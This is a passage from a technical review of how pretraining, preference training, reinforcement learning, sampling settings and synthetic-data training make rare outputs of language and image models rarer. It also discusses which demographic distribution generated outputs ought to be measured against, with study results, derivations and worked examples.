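In a second study, *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six language models on some of the same survey data and got nearly the opposite result. They used the World Values Survey to teach the models how people in 14 countries answer questions about religion, trust and other values. They then asked each model to answer as particular people, described by traits such as country, age, sex, class and education, and compared its answers with those of real respondents.

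The researchers trained each model twice, once on the full training data and once without the United States and Australia. The ranges for all the models were:

| | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers from different countries (0–100) | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers matching the most common human choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

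Before fine-tuning, the models chose the majority answer too rarely. Afterwards, nine of the twelve fine-tuned versions chose it more often than people do, and the models used barely more than one option per question. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much", while 53.8% of people said they somewhat trusted them.

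The study's alignment score nevertheless rose by up to 11.9 points. The score compares each simulated answer with a real one, so it favors guessing the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions will match a random person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always says A will match 60% of the time. The score can therefore improve even if the model stops giving B altogether.

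Despite the average gains, agreement with the human answers fell in every model family for one Nigerian persona (a described person for the model to imitate). In the Qwen models, it fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues present this as a risk for minority groups. It shows that an average gain can hide a large loss, but it is a single case.

The amount of training data may partly explain the disagreement with Skobelev and colleagues, who found that models approached the human level as the number of examples grew. Zhang and colleagues trained on only 20 respondents per country, in a single pass. The method of choosing answers also matters, because always taking the most likely option produces answers with little variety even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

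A model can match how often a population gives each answer and still misrepresent that population, because people's opinions are correlated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans, women and conservatives, with an ordinary model prompted to answer as a member of each group. The fine-tuned models were closer to the World Values Survey on individual questions, but the prompted model was slightly better at matching the correlations between questions.

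Neither method reproduced the human correlations. This matters because a model can give two minority opinions at the right rates and still rarely produce a simulated person who holds both. Each correlation was calculated from the averages of only ten overlapping groups, so the small difference between the methods means little.

### Simulated people and empty tails

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, describe a similar loss, which they call persona collapse, in simulated populations. They invented 1,144 people, each with 26 characteristics, and had eight fine-tuned models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

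The 44 answers served as coordinates for comparing the populations with the nearest-neighbour coverage measure developed for images. The models covered 6% to 80% of the real respondents' neighbourhoods. Most of the simulated populations formed a few clusters near the centre of the human distribution and left its tails empty. Increasing the number of simulated people from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage.

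Extra training in role-play left even more of the human range empty:

| Model | Human neighbourhoods reached | Effective number of answer options, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 3.36 |
| After role-play fine-tuning | 16% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 3.23 |
| After role-play fine-tuning | 56% | 2.35 |
| A version with reinforcement learning as well | 38% | 3.58 |
| People | | 3.69 |

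After role-play training, the Llama model gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning made Qwen's answers more varied, and the last version's use of the five options was almost as varied as people's. But its answers covered fewer real respondents than those of either earlier version, so the added variety did not match the variation among people. Measuring variety without a human reference would have missed this.

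The invented people came from many countries, and their combinations of characteristics did not match any real population, so the design may explain some of the gap from the American respondents. This matters less for the comparisons before and after training, which used the same invented people. The effect also depended on the task. On moral questions, for which the study had no human reference, the same role-play training widened the Llama model's effective range of answers from 2.99 options to 4.27.

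Xiao and colleagues excluded base models because a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail to play a role for that reason alone. Their results therefore concern additional fine-tuning and don't measure how much of the collapse was already present after pretraining.

### Defaults and requests

If a model rarely produces something by default, a user can often still get it by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer found that fine-tuning can make asking less effective too. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some on work and family, topics they had left out of training.

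Supervised fine-tuning soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. As training continued, they became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. Preference training and reinforcement learning from human preferences had similar effects. The models had learned from multiple-choice questions, but the same changes appeared later when they answered in their own words.

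In most failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested view, so it was not simply refusing to give that answer. Brief training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues could therefore largely distinguish a narrow range of default answers from an inability to give others.

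The main experiments compare each model with its earlier versions, not with a human distribution. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of a commercial model, so the study shows what strong pressure can do but not how often it happens in practice. For an auditor, the result means that a model that can produce an output on request before fine-tuning may not be able to afterwards.

### Elias, Elara and Mara

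Character names are easy to count and to compare with human writing. Hamilton and Mimno, who found the same few names and lighthouses in stories from four current models, also measured how often these words appear in published novels and in the fiction used to train Olmo 3. The rates per million words were:

| | Models' stories | Fiction in fine-tuning data | Fiction in pretraining data | Published novels |
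|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in published novels. Such names are more common in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data, but far more common in the models' stories than in either. At least one of the 11 typical words appeared in 3.0% of the training stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning, compared with 88.3% of the models' own stories.

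These figures suggest that fine-tuning caused the gap, but they don't prove it, because the study did not generate stories with a base model. The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The models responded to bare requests such as "Write a story", whereas much of the fiction in the fine-tuning data is fan fiction, whose characters already have names.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured the same habit in 20 models without using a list of suspicious names. They calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same first name. With ordinary prompts, it averaged 7.3%, about the same as if a model used only 14 names, each equally often. The study doesn't give the chance for human fiction, so this measures only how varied the models' names are. They also tested only finished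 models. As with most demographic attributes, nobody has counted names in the base model's outputs.

### Women's share at each stage

Very few studies track a demographic group's share of outputs from the base model through fine-tuning and compare it with the group's real-world share at each step. The clearest example is *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, October 2026). The researchers had four versions of Olmo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. They then used a classifier to identify the gender in each story and compared the results with US workforce figures for 2025.

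The base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce in most of the occupations, and every stage of fine-tuning widened the gap. Relative to the base model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For three possible starting shares, these odds imply:

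| Women in the base model's stories | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

So fine-tuning worsened an existing shortage of men in most of these occupations. Carpenters, mechanics and workers in other strongly male occupations remained the least likely to be women. A higher share of women could bring the stories closer to the workforce in those trades, but the regression applies the same odds ratio to every occupation, so it can't show whether this happened. The classifier is also unreliable for such small shares, because it assigned the wrong gender to 5.5% of the stories in a test where the prompt stated the gender.

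The share of women changed most between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, but this result is also the least certain. The base model continued a first-person description, while the later versions were told to write a story about someone, and that difference alone could have changed the share. The later versions all received the same instruction, so comparing them is fairer, but the increase among them is much smaller and the confidence intervals overlap.

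The fine-tuning data don't obviously explain the increase. Female words such as "she" and "woman" were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the supervised fine-tuning examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

Gadhia and colleagues also found that stories about male workers became 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in meaning after fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite for stories from the same family of models. The change of prompt may explain this increase too, or the detailed worker profiles may have left the base model less room to vary. Either way, the direction of the change can depend on the experiment, even for one family of models and one type of writing.

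Finished models from other developers show a similar surplus of women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. The study didn't test the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the surplus came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

The closest earlier work, by Thaler and colleagues (2026), traced links between gender and occupation from an older Olmo model's training documents to its outputs. According to Gadhia and colleagues, the base model exaggerated the imbalances in its documents, and fine-tuning partly reduced them. The effect of fine-tuning on gender imbalances may therefore differ even between two generations of the same model family. No published study appears to have tracked the share of a smaller group, such as Black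 or disabled people, through the base model and each stage of fine-tuning and compared it with the group's share of the population.

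## Which parts of training and sampling remove rare outputs?

The evidence that any one stage of training makes rare outputs rarer comes mostly from mathematics and controlled experiments. Several steps can have this effect, but each has it only under certain conditions.

### Pretraining

It is hard to tell whether a model gives rare English sentences too little probability, because nobody knows their true probabilities. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output distribution as the language, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

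The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. They gave the excess probability to ill-formed sentences rather than to common ones. The researchers made these ill-formed sentences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

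Some of this underestimation would occur with any imperfect model. Over sentences drawn from the language, the average of log(model's probability ÷ true probability) equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can never be positive. The more informative findings are that the model underestimated rare sentences most and that nonsense gained probability. But underestimating rare sentences doesn't necessarily make rare kinds of output rarer. If stories about deaf characters and stories about hearing characters each lose 5% of their probability to nonsense, their proportions among readable stories stay the same.

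Larger models have much the same problem with prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) explains this with the singleton count behind the Good–Turing estimate. In its simplified account, a model that generates a token it saw only once in training can't continue properly, and the text deteriorates. If the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, the chance of generating such a token shrinks with the number of training tokens *m* as *m*^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much data therefore cuts the chance by a factor of 2.2 for computer code, where α is about 1.5, but only 1.3 for stories, where α is about 1.1.

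To test this, Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of base models' own text with their log loss on human text, the average −log(probability) of the tokens people wrote. The two should be equal. In four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was too high and rose as the text went on. Larger models did moderately better on code but hardly better on prose, roughly as the theory predicts.

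Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) and lowering the temperature both reduced the entropy, but they also made human text less probable under the model. Pretraining leaves rare legitimate text mixed with nonsense, and the usual ways of suppressing the nonsense also suppress some of the legitimate text.

### How preference training sharpens a split

Preference training turns raters' choices between answers into rewards. The standard method gives each answer *y* a reward *r*(*y*), chosen so that the share *p* of raters who prefer *y* to another answer *y*′ satisfies

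*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

It then looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β × Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero, with a constant *c* to make the probabilities add up to 1:

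*r*(*y*) − β ln[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] − β − *c* = 0

Solving for π(*y*) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). For two answers, this gives

π(*y*)/π(*y*′) = [π_ref(*y*)/π_ref(*y*′)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/β)

The main result of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is that each answer's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times its preference share raised to the power 1/β. The result also holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

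According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. If raters split 60 to 40 and β is 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. For answers that start out equally likely, the less popular one ends up with these shares:

| Raters' preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
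| 60 to 40 | 40% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that preference training would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly care which it uses. Under their formula, this requires at least a slight preference, because an exact tie leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged.

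Sharpening can also make a rare answer common. Suppose an answer starts at 2% and β is 0.1. If 40% of raters prefer it to the alternative, its share falls to 0.04%, but if 60% prefer it, its share rises to 54%. Even very small preferences can therefore matter. In Olmo 3's stories about workers, the odds that a worker was a woman rose by a factor of about 1.2 during preference training. At β = 0.1, it would be enough for raters to choose the story about a woman 50.5% of the time, although nobody has shown that rater preferences caused the change.

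The formula describes a model trained to the optimum, with rewards that match the raters' preferences exactly. Real training usually stops earlier, and the two answers in a pair differ in many ways at once. That may be why the preference stage reduced variety in the Olmo 3 models much less than the table might suggest. Sharpening can also be useful. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the data Slocum and colleagues used, and where the disagreement is just error, following the majority gives better answers.

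### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often uses the same objective, with a reward *R* from a scoring rule or a trained reward model. When variety disappears, researchers commonly blame poor exploration or the type of penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the objective itself can demand a single dominant answer. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of output.) For any two outputs *a* and *b*, the optimum satisfies

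π(*a*)/π(*b*) = [π_ref(*a*)/π_ref(*b*)] × exp[(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β]

If β is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The fully trained model would practically never give the second-best answer, even if it is almost as good.

The advantage needed for near-total dominance depends on where an answer starts. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how models settle on one problem-solving strategy, implies that a strategy with a starting share *s* ends up with at least 1 − ε of the outputs if its reward exceeds every other strategy's by

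β ln[(1 − *s*)(1 − ε)/(*s*ε)]

A strategy that starts at 10% therefore reaches 99% with an advantage of 6.8β. At β = 0.01, that is less than 0.07.

When two outputs earn equal rewards, their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where an automatic checker gives every correct solution the same reward. If the reference model uses one correct method 95 times for every 5 times it uses another, the optimum keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse because training never makes the rare method as likely as the common one. In terms of under-sampling, though, training has only preserved the reference model's existing shortfall.

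*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The results don't conflict, because that proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero. In the table above, the answer that 20% of raters prefer ends up with a probability of about one in a million when β is 0.1. This is consistent with the proof, but an auditor would almost certainly never see the answer.

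Without a KL penalty, even equally good outcomes can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized model that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient of the average reward. For outcomes *i* and *j* with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ,

rate of change of ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

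where *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. The more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster because its own probability multiplies its advantage.

Suppose two good outcomes have shares of 60% and 30% and each gets a reward of 1, while a bad outcome has the other 10% and gets no reward. When the bad outcome has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at about 79% and 20%. When it reaches 0.1%, they are at 91% and 9%, although this second drop takes roughly ten times as long as the first.

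Sinha and colleagues call such a collapse unavoidable, even with equal rewards, but their equation produces this result only if some worse outcome remains possible. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In their experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

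### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of rare outputs more to preference data than to the training algorithm. People tend to favour text that feels familiar, and the paper reports this "typicality bias" in existing preference datasets. When answers are equally good, the bias can lead people to choose the more familiar one.

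To see how, suppose that raters consider all the answers equally good but give a small bonus for familiarity, and that familiar answers are the ones the reference model finds likely. If the bonus is α ln π_ref(*y*), substituting it for the reward in the earlier formula makes π(*y*) proportional to

π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β)

With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2, so an answer that starts at 10%, with the alternative at 90%, falls to 1.2%. With β at 0.01, the answer practically disappears.

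Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preferences doesn't remove raters' bias toward conventional answers, because even a perfectly estimated reward includes it. But the bias makes an answer rarer only if raters find it less familiar than the alternatives. An answer that raters know well but the model seldom gives would become more common.

Language models used as raters also tend to favour predictable text. If fine-tuning strengthens this preference, it could start a feedback loop in which models used as raters push their successors towards more predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges, though a judge may already have that preference before post-training.

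### Temperature and cutoffs

Sampling settings can remove outputs that survived training. Suppose a model is choosing the next token from four options with probabilities of 60, 25, 12 and 3%. The settings change these shares as follows:

| Setting | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 61.9% | 25.8% | 12.4% | 0 |
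| Temperature 0.6 | 76.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.9 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 49.1% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% |

Top-p of 0.95 deletes D because the first three options add up to 97%. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. At *T* = 0.6, this leaves D with a sixth of its original probability. Combining the two settings can also delete options more common than D. At a temperature of 0.6, A and B together have 94% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 deletes C as well.

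Cutoffs remove individual tokens, so their effect on a kind of output depends on how the model expresses it. If a single choice between "he" and "she" determines the gender of a story's hero, a cutoff could remove female heroes entirely. A kind of output that the model can introduce at many points is harder to eliminate. But a cutoff can remove a hundred rare surnames at once, even if together they are fairly common.

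Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, measured how often cutoffs rule out words that people actually used. They chose 100 moderately rare words, such as "crimson" and "folly", and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. They gave a model the text leading up to the word and checked whether every token of the word would survive the cutoff. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 cases in which it does. With default or recommended settings, or the closest ones tested, the results included:

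| Model | Word Coverage Score | Words ruled out in all ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 14.4% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base model | 17.3% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | 5.9% | 57% |

The two versions of Gemma 4 had the same settings and token vocabulary, so the difference between them comes from fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning can push words below a cutoff they would otherwise have cleared. But the effect varies a lot between models. Averaged over all matched pairs and settings, the score fell only from 29.0% to 27.7%, and fine-tuning improved the results for Gemma 3 12B.

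A model can score low on a word without having lost it. Any given rare word is unlikely at any given point in a text, so even a perfect model with a top-p of 0.95 would rule out up to 5% of the tokens that people write, mostly in rare words. The old books may also have made the words harder to predict. The score also misses part of the problem, because it doesn't count words that survive the cutoff with too little probability.

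### Why a higher temperature mostly adds errors

Raising the temperature makes rare outputs more likely, and at 1.5 it more than doubles option D's share in the example. But a real model also gives some probability to tens of thousands of other tokens, most of which make no sense at that point, and a higher temperature raises their combined share too.

Suppose the four options share 99% of the probability in the same proportions as before, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the other 1%, with one millionth each. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the invalid tokens' total to 41%, but D's share only from 3% to 3.9%. If the model made ten such choices in a row, the chance of avoiding every invalid token would fall from 90% to about 0.5%.

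*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), a study of 14 language models, distinguishes two faults behind this problem. A model has poor shape calibration if it gives a few valid tokens far too much probability and leaves the other valid tokens in a long tail with invalid ones. It has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, so that no cutoff can keep all the valid tokens without letting in invalid ones.

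To check how the model ranked valid and invalid tokens, the researchers took a partly written answer, tried many possible next tokens, and had the model complete each version. A language model then judged whether each result was valid. In a story task with Qwen3.5 35B, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so moving the cutoff to include more valid tokens quickly let in invalid ones too. The trade-off became worse over the next two tokens, and larger models were only slightly better.

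Sampling only from tokens known to be valid can recover some of the lost variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens they had labelled valid, then let the model continue normally. Variety in meaning was 0.40 with this method, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for top-p. The standard deviations were about 0.15, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

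When asked to name a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so a cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens could give perfect validity and nearly equal shares at a suitable temperature. The usual cutoffs failed because they can't determine how many tokens are valid. For random digits, even a cutoff that kept the right number of tokens didn't achieve both goals.

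The study also proves that the losses multiply. It assumes that all valid tokens rank first and that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before it. If nearly all outputs must be valid, each choice between several valid tokens at least halves the fraction of valid outputs that the model effectively uses, so after ten such choices the fraction is below a thousandth.

These results measure variety against equal shares for all valid outputs. That standard suits random digits, but not attributes such as a nurse's gender, where the real shares are unequal. The finding about invalid tokens doesn't depend on that standard. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a preference-trained model sampled at temperature 1.4 wrote one story that gave its fictional doctor a new name and another that broke down into fragments of computer code.

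### Guidance in image models

Image generators have a setting called guidance that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. The generator turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. In the basic form of guidance, each step follows the direction

∇ log *p*(*x*) + λ∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*)

Here *x* is the picture and *c* is the prompt. The first term makes the picture more realistic, and the second makes it easier to recognize as an example of the prompt. With λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the pictures follow the model's learned distribution for the prompt. A higher λ multiplies each picture's probability by a further *p*(*c* | *x*)^(λ − 1), so it favours the most recognizable examples.

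Suppose that 20% of the doctors a model generates without extra guidance are women. If the model assigns the label "doctor" a probability of 90% for the male doctors but only 60% for the female ones, raising the guidance strength λ from 1 to 5 multiplies the odds of a woman by (0.6/0.9)⁴, or about 0.2. The share of women falls to 4.7%. Real generators follow this formula only approximately, and guidance would increase the share of a group with a higher label probability.

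Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* that reducing classifier-free guidance, the standard method, gives more varied pictures, but they often stray from the prompt. They also show that guidance strength is not the only thing that limits variety. Flux.1-dev drew nearly the same picture each time for "a portrait photo of a woman", but adding noise to the model's internal features made its pictures more varied. The experiment measured general variety, so it doesn't show which groups guidance makes rarer.

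### Training on model-written data

Training a model on another model's outputs can carry any of these losses into the next model. In the extreme case, each generation trains only on the outputs of the one before. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a proof by Shumailov and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero if every generation fits a new distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last one.

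Kinds of output can disappear in the same way. A kind with a 2% share may be missing from a small training set by chance, and a model that only reproduces its training data cannot bring it back. If only chance changes the shares from one round of training to the next, the kind has a 98% chance of eventually vanishing.

Chance reduces diversity very slowly when the training set is large. The probability that two random outputs are of different kinds falls by a fraction 1/*n* of its value each generation, where *n* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, halving that probability would take about 700,000 generations.

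Systematic losses happen much faster. If every generation's outputs are sampled at a temperature of 0.6, option D in the earlier example falls from 3% to 0.5% in the first generation and 0.02% in the second. Olmo 3's Think models are a loose parallel because they lost most of their variety when they learned from two other models' solutions. However, those two models weren't Olmo's predecessors, and their solutions covered a different mix of tasks from the pretraining data.

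Keeping the original data can prevent the collapse. Kazdan and colleagues proved that if each generation's outputs join a growing pool that still includes the real data, the variance levels off instead of shrinking to zero. With 200 samples per generation, the expected final variance under their formula is 99% of the original. This result is about overall variance, so it doesn't guarantee that every rare kind of output keeps its share.

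The protection also fails if developers add only outputs that resemble a preferred example. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance then shrinks to zero even though the real data stay in the pool, because those data make up an ever smaller part of it. Suppose a hospital trains on synthetic scans, keeping only those that look like its own patients' scans. Its training data will gradually lose the conditions that its patients rarely have, even if every scan it keeps is realistic. In theory, the hospital could avoid this by checking the synthetic scans against data that represent all patients, but a single hospital seldom has such data.

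## Which distribution should a model's outputs follow?

A user asks an image generator for a batch of pictures and wants 30% of the people in them to belong to a certain group. The group makes up 2% of the population and is one of ten categories. In the finished pictures, its share is 4%. The three candidate targets give three different verdicts:

| Target | Share it calls for | Representation ratio | Verdict |
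|---|---|---|---|
| World frequency | 2% | 2.0 | Twice too common |
| Equal shares | 10% | 0.4 | 2.5 times too rare |
| The user's request | 30% | 0.13 | 7.5 times too rare |

All three verdicts are based on the same measurement, so more pictures or a better classifier wouldn't settle the disagreement. The auditor has to argue for a target. Here the user named a figure, which is a strong reason to follow the request, but most prompts don't include a figure.

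### Which world?

The main argument for matching world frequency is that people form their beliefs partly from pictures. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. A generator that follows the real shares should at least not mislead people about them.

An auditor who accepts this argument still has to choose a reference population. White people are about 11% of the world's population, according to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, but non-Hispanic White people are 58% of US residents. If 35% of the people a model draws are White, their representation ratio is 3.2 relative to the world and 0.6 relative to the US. Three of the eight models in that study drew White faces more than 80% of the time, which is too often by either standard.

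Job titles raise the same problem, even for an auditor who has chosen job holders as the reference. Women hold 33.0% of chief executive posts in the United States, but *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) reports that they hold only about 10% of those posts in Fortune 500 companies. If 20% of the chief executives a model generated were women, the ratio of the model's share to the reference share would be 0.6 using the first figure and 2.0 using the second.

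A common objection to using workforce figures as a target is that they reflect any discrimination in schooling, hiring and promotion. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), an audit of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, raises this objection to its own benchmarks, which include US labour statistics. All three generators exaggerated the disparities in those benchmarks, so a more equal target would have made their measured errors larger.

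Developers could also aim to match the training data. Richter and colleagues cite Evans and colleagues, who call a system truthful if its outputs match external facts and honest if they match what it learned from its data. About 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images were women, compared with about 15% of engineers in the US workforce. A model that showed women as 25% of engineers would be honest in this sense but not truthful. Comparing outputs with the training data is a good way to find out whether training distorted the shares, but the training data is a weak target because it reflects whatever people happened to photograph and put online.

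### What does an open request ask for?

The main argument for following a user's request for a specific mix of people is that the user usually knows what the pictures are for. But requests leave much unspecified. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car". The prompt doesn't name a country, but the picture has to show some country's banknotes and put the steering wheel on one side. The generator therefore has to choose a place, and that choice affects which population seems relevant.

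Researchers disagree about what a model should do with the details a prompt leaves open. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls it "attribute hallucination" when a model adds a property that the prompt doesn't imply, such as making "a doctor" male or "a wedding cake" tall, tiered and white. Read literally, this definition would count every picture of a doctor whose gender is apparent as a hallucination, even in a perfectly balanced set. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on an image generator, says that a model has to fill in the unspecified parts of a scene to produce a good picture. Google therefore checks the distribution of perceived age, gender and skin tone over many generic prompts.

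Hutchinson and colleagues also discuss drawing an ambiguous picture or returning a set of varied pictures. A varied set lets users pick what they had in mind, but it doesn't settle what proportions the pictures should follow, and a set of four can't include most small groups.

A general preference for variety can override what the user requested. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began offering pictures of people, users found that it was drawing German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various ethnicities, and Google paused the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. However, the tuning "failed to account for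 cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan's examples of requests that the app should follow exactly include "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", and people in particular historical settings.

A natural rule is to follow the request first and apply a demographic target only to what it leaves open. This is easy with the teacher and the veterinarian, because the prompt states the attribute. But a prompt for German soldiers in 1943 may not mention ethnicity, so the model has to infer the restriction from history. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* therefore proposes a separate reference distribution for each prompt. In its example, an auditor shouldn't penalize a model for drawing no women when the prompt asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament. Someone still has to choose the distribution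 for each prompt, which the paper calls a main challenge.

Giving each group an equal share of the outputs can override a request in the same way. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), which describes a tool for adjusting the demographics of generated pictures, gives the example of a user who wants pictures of children in science and technology for a presentation. The first five pictures all seem to show boys, so the user chooses the tool's parity setting. That setting balances age as well as gender and ethnicity, and one of the children becomes an older woman.

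### Equal shares and the choice of categories

The best argument for giving every group an equal share of outputs is that users would see small groups more often. If a group is 2% of the population and a model matches that share, a user who generates ten pictures has an 82% chance of seeing nobody from the group. If the model instead gives ten groups equal shares, the chance falls to 35%.

Some evidence suggests that who appears in generated pictures affects people's views. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments in which participants looked at six generated pictures and then answered a question. People who saw three men and three women gave less biased answers, by the study's measure, than people who saw no pictures. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to an AI or an artist made no significant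 difference. The other sets showed only men, so the results don't show whether equal shares reduce bias more than the real proportions would.

The strongest objection to equal shares is that they depend on how the auditor divides people into categories. With two categories, White and Asian, each gets half of the outputs. If the auditor splits the Asian category into South Asian and East Asian, each of the three categories gets a third, so the total for Asian people rises to two thirds although the population has not changed. Skin tone has the same problem. Google's audit of Imagen 3 sorts the ten Monk tones into four bands. The two darkest tones would together get 25% of the outputs if the four bands had equal shares, but 20% if the ten tones did. A population target avoids this problem because the subgroups' shares add up to the whole group's share.

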